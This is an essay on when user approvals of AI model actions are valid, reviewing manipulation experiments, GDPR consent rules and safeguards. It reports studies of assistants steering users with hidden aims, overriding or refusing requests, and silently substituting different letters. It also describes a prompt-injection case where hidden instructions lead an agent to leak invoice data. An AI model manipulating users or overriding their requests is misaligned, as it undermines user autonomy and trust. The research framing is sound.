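In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for harmful choices. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations, each with one good option and three bad ones, and talked to an assistant before making a final choice. In financial situations, participants moved to a harmful option 61.4% of the time if the assistant had a hidden aim and 28.3% of the time if it was neutral (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In emotional situations, such as handling a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%.

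Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made no significant difference, so a hidden aim was enough without them. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. But they had nothing real at stake and might have been more careful with their own money.

Steering can also affect opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. Sharma and colleagues, who cite the experiment, would count this as action distortion.

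None of these experiments varied how much people depended on the assistant. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could make persuasion stronger by building trust, or weaker by making people sceptical. The experiments do show that the provider's instructions can matter a great deal even when the user has no history with the assistant. This favours the view that an approval is suspect when the provider benefits from it. It also suggests that a test focused on long-term dependence would miss many people whose decisions an assistant has shaped.

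### When a user changes direction

A long history with an assistant could also make it harder for a user to change her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets the picture it has built up of a user override her current request without her permission. In one public report, someone asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination, and refused.

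To test this, Yang had six models talk through a business decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to bring Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four. The five models that Yang could retest complied all 130 times when there was no earlier conversation, so the request alone doesn't explain the failures to comply.

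Of the 197 messages supplied, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 supplied one that announced a pause or delay instead.

Yang then tested what people do with a message like that in an experiment with 360 participants. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter supporting it with help from an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. When another investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

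When the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation letter participants had asked for, 45 of 60 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation. Participants who got the substitute letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those who got the letter they asked for.

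Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Their approvals are about the clearest examples of invalid approval in any of these studies, because they had asked for one thing and the assistant gave them another as if it were the same. They approved the letter as a cancellation because its place in the conversation implied that it was one. A fair-opportunity theorist could object that the whole letter was on the screen, but what a person consents to depends on how it is described to them.

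The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend the investment. Some may have accepted the assistant's idea, and others may have adjusted their wishes to match what they had just sent. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway, because 43% of the participants whose assistant complied also ended up preferring suspension. Even a complete reversal after talking to an assistant is therefore weak evidence that the assistant caused it.

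Everyone in this experiment had the same short history with the assistant, so it doesn't show that a longer relationship makes people easier to redirect. Fewer people sent a letter when the assistant openly questioned the withdrawal, but reminding them of their own earlier reasons had no detectable extra effect. The evidence that history matters comes from the models, which became more likely to resist or alter an instruction after a long conversation. Ana's assistant has two years of her messages. If she suddenly wants to spend her savings on a sailing course, it might treat this as a lapse and draft an enquiry instead of the booking she asked for.

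An assistant has good reason to resist a request if the user told it earlier not to give that kind of help. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

### Is later regret evidence that an approval was invalid?

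Users who are satisfied at the time may feel differently later. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers treat such remarks as a sign that the action didn't fit the person's values.

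But people also regret valid decisions that turn out badly. Ana might understand the savings product, choose it freely, and still regret it when her roof leaks in the third year. Many of the messages in Sharma and colleagues' cases had led to rejection or a worse conflict, which would make almost anyone wish they hadn't sent them. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "I wish I hadn't" because it is about who made the decision, not how it turned out. Still, people whose plans have failed often look for someone else to blame.

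Some users never regret an invalid approval. The influence that distorted their decision can also keep them from seeing what was wrong with it. Most of the users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still believed them afterward, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships.

A made-up example shows why regret might be weak evidence that an approval was invalid. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 approvals are invalid, and users come to regret 30% of the invalid ones and 15% of the valid ones. They will regret 165 approvals, of which only 30, or 18%, are invalid. Among the 835 they don't regret, 70, or 8%, are invalid. A regretted approval is therefore about twice as likely to be invalid as one users don't regret, but most regretted approvals are valid, and users don't regret most of the invalid ones.

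Regret is more informative when it comes from learning how the decision was made. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or swap it for a dollar. They then revealed which books the system had promoted and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among participants whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among those who had used an ordinary search. Participants hadn't had time to find out whether the book was good, so disappointment with it can't explain the difference.

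The researchers call the drop modest, but only 30% to 39% of participants had wanted to keep their book in the first place, so about one in seven of those people changed their minds. Of those who still wanted to keep their book, some had presumably found one they wanted to read, and some may still have been swayed by the chatbot's sales pitch.

Standing by a choice doesn't prove that it was valid when it was made. If Ana discovers that the provider took a commission on her savings transfer and decides to keep the product anyway, she gives permission from then on, but she may not have given it before. English law allows for this by letting the weaker party choose whether to cancel. Her lack of regret is therefore a better reason not to reverse the transfer than to think she validly approved it.

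If Ana learns about the commission and wishes she had refused, even though the product is doing well, her regret is fairly strong evidence that her approval depended on not knowing. Regret that begins when a rival bank raises its rates is hardly evidence of this. Even the first kind of regret isn't conclusive, because the missing fact also has to be one that the provider should have told her. Ana might also have refused if she had known which football team the bank's chairman supports, but the provider had no duty to tell her that.

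## Approving the use of personal data

When Ana approves the savings transfer, her money moves once, on a date she can look up. But if she approves the use of her conversations, the provider may use them for years without her noticing. If that decision was a bad one, she won't find out from a late fee or a missing balance, as she could with the transfer.

The effects are also hard to predict, because Ana knows what she wrote but not what a company could work out from it. *Can AI be Consentful?* describes how the American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby goods, and later discovered that she was pregnant. The chapter treats this as part of a "scope problem", in which people who agree to the use of their data can't foresee everything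 a company may infer or generate from it.

Undoing the decision is harder still, because once training has changed a model, Ana's messages aren't stored in a separate part of it that the provider could delete. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods, one of which divides the training data into parts so that a provider can remove someone's data without retraining from scratch. According to the chapter, these methods are computationally difficult at scale and can't take back what a model has already produced.

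Taken strictly, the scope problem would rule out consent to almost anything, since patients can't foresee every consequence of an operation either. It seems enough for Ana to have a fair idea of the kinds of use and their worst likely consequences. A provider can make this easier by asking for less, for example by promising not to infer anything about her health.

### The European standard

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove that it obtained that consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets each of these words in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

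Specific consent means a separate choice for each purpose, and a purpose like "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. To be informed, Ana must know at least who wants the data, which data, and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. The company can't hide this in its general terms. Unambiguous consent takes a clear affirmative act, so failing to opt out isn't consent. Consent is free only if Ana has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it.

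Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival whose customers agree to marketing with one click when they buy tickets online, but have to phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. After a withdrawal, the company must stop processing the data and delete it unless it has another lawful reason to keep it. Processing based on the consent before it was withdrawn remains lawful.

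Under the regulation, consent is presumed not to be free when a company makes a service conditional on consent to uses of data that the service doesn't need. The EDPB expects exceptions to be very rare. In another of its examples, a bank asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If the bank would close their accounts or raise their fees for refusing, their consent isn't free.

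A company can avoid the problem by offering a genuinely equivalent service without the extra data use. It can't point to a competitor's service, because its customers' freedom would then depend on what other companies sold.

Under Miller and Wertheimer's test, a new customer could validly trade her data for an assistant. European law is stricter and would presume that her consent isn't free. This presumption prevents some people from making a trade they understand and want, but it means nobody has to work out which customers could really have refused.

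### Is dependence an imbalance of power?

According to a GDPR recital, which guides how the regulation is interpreted, consent shouldn't be a valid basis for using personal data where there is a "clear imbalance" between a person and the organization asking, such as a public authority. The European Data Protection Board applies the same reasoning to employers, because workers who depend on their jobs are unlikely to refuse a request without fearing the consequences. It adds that dependence arising from a relationship or special circumstances may create a strong presumption that someone isn't free to consent.

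The EDPB (2024) comes closer to Ana's situation in an opinion on large online platforms that ask users to consent or pay. It says these platforms should assess case by case whether there is an imbalance of power, considering factors including their market position, lock-in, and how much the person relies on the service. The last two factors distinguish Ana from someone who installed the assistant yesterday. But the opinion isn't about AI assistants, and a small provider could argue that it lacks a large platform's market power.

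In 2019 the German competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant market position by making users accept data collection from other services and websites. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2023 that dominance doesn't by itself rule out valid consent, but is an important factor in deciding whether consent was free.

Practical dependence fits the idea of an imbalance best. Like an employee, Ana might agree because she can't risk upsetting an arrangement that keeps her household running. Emotional dependence fits less well, but the EDPB also treats consent as invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence of any kind prevents a person from exercising free will. An assistant that sounded hurt when she declined could exert such pressure. Informational dependence mostly raises the separate question of whether her consent is informed.

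An imbalance doesn't make consent impossible. The EDPB describes an employer who lets a film crew work in part of an office and offers equivalent desks elsewhere to anyone who doesn't want to appear. The employees still depend on their jobs, but they have nothing to fear from refusing this request. Ana's provider could do the same by guaranteeing that her assistant will work just as well if she refuses. It could give every user this guarantee, so it wouldn't have to find out which ones are dependent.

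### Using data without consent

Consent is only one of six lawful bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. Another is that the processing is necessary for a contract. The assistant has to read Ana's mail to answer it, so the provider doesn't need separate consent and, in the EDPB's view, shouldn't ask for it. A third is a "legitimate interest", such as a business purpose, that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The person can object, but the company doesn't have to ask first.

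AI companies often rely on legitimate interest to train their models, though this is legally disputed, according to the German technology site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A reform called the Digital Omnibus would settle much of the dispute in the companies' favour. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the EU's member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects this to happen in February. The existing rules apply until the institutions agree.

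The member states' text would add an Article 88bis allowing companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick interprets this to mean that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object whatever the legal basis. Training data could contain sensitive information, such as health data, only incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

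The privacy campaigners at noyb read the article as a general permission. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) argues that the listed safeguards would apply even if the article didn't mention them, which suggests that listing them adds little. It also argues that AI companies' profits would typically override privacy. This prediction probably goes too far if companies still have to weigh the two honestly, but either reading would let Ana's provider train on many of her conversations without asking her.

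That would make the training lawful, but it wouldn't mean she had approved it. Legitimate interest is a legal basis for using data without someone's permission, so the provider couldn't describe her failure to object as approval. If the provider asks for her consent, it has to respect her answer. The EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people that a use depends on their consent while relying on another basis.

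Ana's messages also contain her sister's medical news and her friends' complaints about their employers. Under the GDPR, people consent to the use of data about themselves, so Ana's approval doesn't cover this information. The provider needs another lawful basis for using it, or has to leave it out.

### Does consenting reduce later autonomy?

*Can AI be Consentful?* describes three ways the autonomy trap could work. Systems built on a person's data may influence how others see that person. Lenders and employers may use predictions from the data to limit the person's options. And a company may generate imitations of someone's voice, writing or appearance that the person can't control.

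These are real harms, but they aren't all losses of autonomy in the same sense. If a lender turns Ana down because of something in her financial history, she has fewer options but can still choose among the rest as well as before. The daughter in the Target story lost control over who knew about her pregnancy but could still make decisions about it. The trap matters most for the validity of later approvals if consenting now makes Ana worse at judging later requests. The chapter makes a conceptual argument and has no data on whether this happens.

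Including a user's conversations in a general model's training data is unlikely to make the model much better at persuading her, because her messages would be a tiny part of that data. Refusing would protect her very little unless many other people refused too.

*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) describes a similar problem with a banking app that offers a small discount to customers who let it track their activity in other apps. Each customer may find the deal worthwhile, but once enough of them accept, what the bank learns about their lives could be worth far more than the discounts. A law could limit that kind of tracking or require the bank to share the proceeds, while an individual customer can only turn down the discount.

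The trap is more plausible for tailored offers, because the provider would use Ana's own history to influence her. Suppose it learns which descriptions appeal to her and when she tends to say yes. Each purchase would then help it choose and time the next offer, and she would have approved this before any of it happened.

Still, the chatbots in the experiments by Salvi et al. and Greubel et al. steered people without any such history, so it isn't clear how much Ana's data would add. Researchers could test this by showing one group of consenting users offers based on their conversations and another group generic offers, then comparing how often each group chose an inferior product.

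### What leaving would cost

If the provider made the data use a condition of service, Ana could refuse only by leaving. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion* summarizes the EDPB's advice that large platforms should consider whether people who refuse would lose content, connections or access to a prominent service. Ana would lose a working record of which account pays which bill and everything the assistant has learned about how she likes things done.

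The usual ways of avoiding data collection may not help much. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that changing the settings and giving up the technology are both false choices. Someone who turns off location tracking in a social media app may still leave it on for a ride-hailing app, and companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gaps. Giving up a smartphone makes it harder to stay in touch with one's community. Kane's argument seems too pessimistic about settings in Ana's case, because a single provider holds the conversations and could honour her refusal by itself.

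The GDPR also gives people a right to portability. Ana can ask for a machine-readable copy of the data she has provided and, where feasible, have it sent directly to another company. This would carry over her messages, but perhaps not what the assistant has inferred from them. She would still have to reconnect her accounts and check that no payment had gone missing, but the move might take one weekend instead of several. The new company would also have her private conversations, so she would have to trust it too.

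If Ana can keep her old messages out of training only by deleting them, she also loses the assistant's memory of her household. But under the EDPB's rules, a company can keep the data it needs to perform its contract even after a person withdraws consent to another use. Ana could therefore stop the tailored offers without losing the records used to pay her bills, but only if the provider has kept the two uses separate.

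Neither the right to data portability nor the right to deletion makes refusal realistic by itself. Portability only helps a user leave, and deleting her messages doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. She needs to be able to refuse before training starts and keep the same assistant. Portability then gives the provider a reason to respect her refusal, because she could leave more easily if it broke its promise.

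### Assistants that accept terms for their users

Ana's assistant may also encounter other companies' privacy terms when it books a hotel or opens an account for her. Leaving these terms to the assistant is tempting. Pasquale and Carter cite one study suggesting that only 0.2% of software buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second, and another estimating that reading privacy policies would take 40 minutes a day.

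They expect people to use automated agents mainly to turn down terms they object to. A user would describe in ordinary language what she wants to avoid, and the agent would refuse it wherever it came up. CLAUDETTE, an earlier research system trained on 50 consumer contracts, detected about 80% of the potentially unfair clauses. They worry most that companies that want data will supply lenient agents of their own, and that app stores run by such companies will rank stricter agents lower.

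Rida (2025) argues in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that when an assistant clicks "I agree", European law always treats a person as the one consenting, because the assistant only expresses someone else's will. The terms therefore bind the user if she gave the assistant the authority to accept them. They generally don't if it went beyond that authority, unless the company offering the terms reasonably believed it was authorized. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets that could carry proof of such authority, for example a statement that an assistant may spend up to €100 for a named person.

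Rida adds that the usual grounds for invalidating consent still apply, including mistake, fraud and the abuse of dependency. Dependency might arise, for instance, when people can reach a service only through the assistant. These arguments extend existing law to new facts, and Rida expects courts to decide in the first cases where assistance becomes manipulation.

The law of agency settles who is bound by a contract more easily than whether someone has consented to a use of their data. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to accept whatever it takes to get a hotel room. This may authorize the booking. But if the hotel also wants to share her travel habits with advertisers, her instruction is hardly specific or informed consent, because she gave it without knowing who would ask for her data or why. A narrower instruction might work, such as allowing hotels she has already used to send her their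 own discounts.

Refusing is much easier to delegate. Ana can tell the assistant to reject every optional use of her data, without knowing which companies will ask, because a refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed. The Commission wanted websites to respect a similar choice about tracking that people would set once in their browsers. The member states removed this from their version, so an assistant would still have to answer each banner separately. They would instead require websites to let people refuse with one click, and to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose.

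An assistant that accepts its own provider's terms is the hardest case to defend. Rida notes that an agent's authority is void if the other party knows the agent is abusing it. Here the other party is the provider, which built the agent and wrote the terms. Even if Ana had once told the assistant to handle routine agreements, the provider couldn't reasonably treat a click by its own software as her consent to new uses of her conversations. Accepting the terms this way would also be the kind of self-dealing that a fiduciary's duty of loyalty forbids.

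### One request or two

Ana's provider asks her to approve training and tailored offers with a single yes. This isn't valid consent under the European standard. In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer asks customers to agree in one step to receive marketing emails and to have their details shared with other companies in its group. The EDPB considers this consent invalid because customers can't accept one without the other.

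The bundle is also a problem for moral validity. Suppose Ana would happily help improve the assistant but doesn't want it to use her conversations to sell her things. If she says yes to both because she cares more about the first, she has agreed to the offers only because the provider tied them to something she wanted. If she says no, the provider loses a permission she would have given.

If the provider made separate requests, her approval of training could be valid. The provider would have to tell her which conversations it would use, that withdrawing later couldn't fully remove the conversations' influence on the model, and whether employees or contractors would read them. People would reasonably expect to be told about human readers. *Can AI be Consentful?* describes users of voice assistants who agreed to recordings for improving the service and learned years later that human contractors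 had been listening, sometimes to intimate conversations. The provider would also have to guarantee that refusing wouldn't affect her service, and still consider itself bound by that guarantee after she refused.

Giving Ana a free choice about the tailored offers should be easy. The EDPB describes a subscriber who lets a fashion retailer tailor its discounts to her shopping history. When she withdraws her consent, she gets the general discounts again, and the EDPB doesn't count this as a detriment because she has lost only the incentive. Ana could refuse the tailored offers and keep using the assistant for everything she uses it for now.

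Informed consent to the offers is much harder to obtain. The provider would have to tell Ana plainly that it will search her private conversations for signs of what she might buy, that it may profit when she does, and that the assistant she relies on for advice will present the offers. If she agreed after reading this, her consent might satisfy the law. But she would be letting the provider use what it knows about her to influence later decisions, when she already depends on its assistant to understand them. That strengthens the case for banning such offers. At the very least, the provider should ask her again before using her conversations to sell her something as consequential as a five-year savings product.

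## Which safeguards make an approval count again

The right remedy for a doubtful approval depends on what is wrong with it. Ana may have misunderstood the request, tapped "approve" without looking, said yes because of the assistant's influence over her, or felt unable to refuse. A clearer screen helps if she misunderstood the request, but not if she felt unable to refuse.

| Defect in the approval | Safeguards that address it | What can defeat them |
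|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding | Requests that state the consequences, comprehension checks | The assistant writes the description or supplies the answers |
| Inattention | Fewer requests, rules set in advance, questions before accepting | Users answer the questions by reflex too |
| Influence | Independent advice, warnings, delay | The adviser shares the assistant's provider or its mistakes |
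| Inability to refuse | A guarantee that refusing costs nothing | The user doesn't believe the guarantee or can't act on it |

Spending limits and reversal rights reduce the harm from an invalid approval, but they don't make an approval any more valid.

### Patients who depend on the doctor who recruits them

Doctors often recruit their own patients for research, so medical ethicists have long had to protect consent within dependent relationships. The best-known rule comes from the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in October 2024). Under the 2013 wording, doctors must be particularly cautious when a possible participant depends on them, and a qualified person who is "completely independent of this relationship" must ask for consent instead.

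*Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) compares eight sets of research guidelines and finds two approaches. One is to have an independent person ask for consent or explain the study. The other is to have the doctor reassure patients that they can refuse or withdraw without any effect on their care. Only two of the eight sets use both.

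Having an independent person ask for consent makes it clear that the request isn't part of ordinary treatment, and patients may find it easier to say no to someone who doesn't treat them. But Dekking and colleagues doubt that research nurses, the usual choice, are independent. The nurses are often under pressure to recruit enough patients, and their jobs may depend on it. They also look after the patients they recruit, who may come to depend on them. Even a complete outsider can't keep the patient's answer from a doctor who is running the study, so a patient who is afraid of disappointing that doctor has the same reason to agree no matter who asks.

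Reassurance addresses this fear directly and takes almost no effort, but patients may understand it and still be unable to act on it. Dekking and colleagues cite an HIV trial in Haiti whose participants understood the study well, including that it was voluntary. Yet 11% gave answers suggesting that their consent was involuntary. One such answer was that a "volunteer" makes an irreversible commitment to stay.

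Dekking and colleagues would therefore combine the two approaches. Someone other than the doctor would ask for consent and tell patients that refusing is safe. Patients could also ask for a trained counsellor from outside the study, who would attend the discussion and help them decide according to their own values. If the study is very specialized, the doctor could still explain it. Nobody had tested this combination when they proposed it.

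A provider could offer a stronger guarantee than a hospital can that refusing won't lead to worse service. It's very hard to tell whether a disappointed doctor has become slightly less attentive, but an outside tester could give the same tasks to the assistants of users who refused a data use and users who agreed to it, then compare the results. The provider has to record Ana's refusal in order to respect it, but her assistant doesn't need access to that record. If she makes the choice on a page the assistant can't read, it can't sound hurt about her refusal or bring it up again later.

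This guarantee should come before any attempt to make Ana think harder. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) extend the theory of consent from medicine to employers and companies. They argue that people can act autonomously even when they obey someone, if they have had room to reflect on that person's influence and then choose to go along with it, but that reflection can't make up for a lack of alternatives.

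### What makes an adviser independent

An adviser who reads only the assistant's summary of the savings product can't tell Ana much she doesn't already know. She needs one who gets the terms from the seller, has no tie to the provider, and earns the same whether or not she goes ahead. She should also choose the adviser herself, as a wife does under the Etridge protocol. Dekking and colleagues warn that patients may not see someone the hospital appoints as independent of their doctor.

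The adviser should also look at the terms before hearing the assistant's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements improves accuracy when people and the AI reach them independently. An adviser who starts from the assistant's conclusion is more likely to agree with it.

Ana's sister may know when Ana will need the money but nothing about savings products, and a professional who understands the products may not know Ana. Professional advice also costs money, and a single consultation could use up the $180 Ana would gain in the first year if the new product pays one percentage point more than her current account. Stevens objects that advice may also fail to free someone already under the assistant's influence.

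A second AI system would be much cheaper and could check every large request. But if it comes from the same provider, it may have the same reason to favour the partner's product and may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own provider.

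Changing providers helps only to a limited extent with this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are not the newest models, but newer ones may be no more independent if errors become more similar as accuracy improves. A model's confidence does not reliably reveal a shared mistake either. On a small set of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that models from two providers both gave with high confidence.

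Taking the majority answer from many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An answer that only one model gives is therefore worth considering, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

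Dissent also affects the person getting the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. People decided more accurately with a small panel than with a single adviser, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Tsuchiya and Baba chose advisers whose predictions varied, so a panel of commercial assistants that make similar errors might help less.

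These results all concern mistakes, but Ana's worry is that her assistant may be promoting the savings product because the seller is its provider's partner. A rival company's assistant may misunderstand the lock-up in the same way, but it has no obvious reason to favor that seller. A second AI system therefore protects better against a conflict of interest than against mistakes on difficult questions. For that protection to work, its company must have no deal with the same seller, and it must read the seller's terms rather than the first assistant's account of them.

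People may also adopt the second assistant's verdict as their own, and if Ana does this, she becomes dependent on two assistants. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), human auditors looked for failures in a chatbot with help from an AI detector. In the conversation turns it flagged, the auditors recorded the same type of failure as the detector 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. The detector may often have been right, but some auditors complained that it reported too much.

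### Warnings during the conversation

A second system can also watch the conversation and warn the user when the assistant seems to be steering her. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points, such as flattering them or describing one option much more warmly. A separate AI model monitored some participants' chats. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and showed a question that the participant could dismiss.

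These warnings reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. However, for the group that received warnings, the monitor also raised an average of four alarms per 28 messages at points where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation.

The warnings didn't measurably improve people's ability to recognize manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. This makes the result hard to interpret if valid approval requires independent judgement. Someone who turns down a hotel because a dog barked, but can't say what was wrong with the recommendation, may have been influenced by the bark instead.

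More detailed warnings had a larger effect in an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). In total, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards that aim in their beliefs, on a 100-point scale. The shift was 3.3 points among people whose screen highlighted the manipulative wording, explained the tactic, and named the incentive behind it.

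These warnings look much more promising than the disclosures and "Sponsored" labels that barely helped in the experiments by Greubel and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues. One possible reason is that a label leaves the user to work out how a conflict of interest has affected the advice, whereas these warnings point to the sentence that steers the user. But the experiments measured different things. Everyone in the study by Smith and colleagues was also talking to a manipulative chatbot, so it can't show how often such warnings would put people off honest advice. The participants also had no long history with the chatbot, and a user who is attached to her assistant might trust it over the warnings.

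### What standing permissions settle

Rules set in advance seem to avoid many of these problems, because the user decides before she is tired and before the assistant has recommended anything. Ting Yan tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 participants who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

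One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

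This is partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, because the same request comes back later. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This shows why the rules added little protection, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. People with rules approved 67% of the requests for unnecessary actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every request individually. Yan's experiment can't explain the difference, though perhaps setting rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control. The group with rules was also small (35 people), and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without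 those late recruits.

Users may want an action that goes beyond the task, and they can validly approve it even though they never asked for it. Of the 34 people who approved each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many were probably glad it had thought of this. It is more worrying that participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule referred such an action to them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but these approvals are weak evidence of a settled preference.

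A standing permission protects a user only to the extent that it settles the decision in advance. All the requests for private information in the experiment went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known this beforehand, and a broad "never" can also block actions that a task requires, as such rules did 11 times across the experiment.

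Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose, but didn't test them. For Ana, "never put my savings into a product that pays my provider" would be more useful than "ask before moving money". It would also protect her from the assistant's influence, because she would adopt it before the assistant described any particular product. She should write the rule without the assistant's help, or the assistant may influence what it says.

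The rule also has to stop what it is meant to stop. Yan built a separate system in which an AI model sorted software tools into categories. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. A spending limit is much more dependable because ordinary software can enforce it by comparing two numbers.

Rules don't necessarily save much time at first either. They reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but setting them up took up most of the time saved. Over a year with an assistant, the savings should be much larger.

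### Requests organized around consequences

When a request does reach the user, it should show her what will happen if she approves, which may not be clear from the command or next step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

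The researchers designed a screen that shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and its combined effect, with links to the evidence. The evidence comes from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account of its own work. They tested this screen against three simpler ones with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for 960 decisions in total.

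| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

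Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the new screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. It did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

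Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Harmful requests were far more common in the study than in ordinary life, which probably kept participants alert. Participants saw correct statements of consequences, but a real system would sometimes get them wrong. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. A user who has learned to trust the screen might be especially likely to approve a violation the monitor misses.

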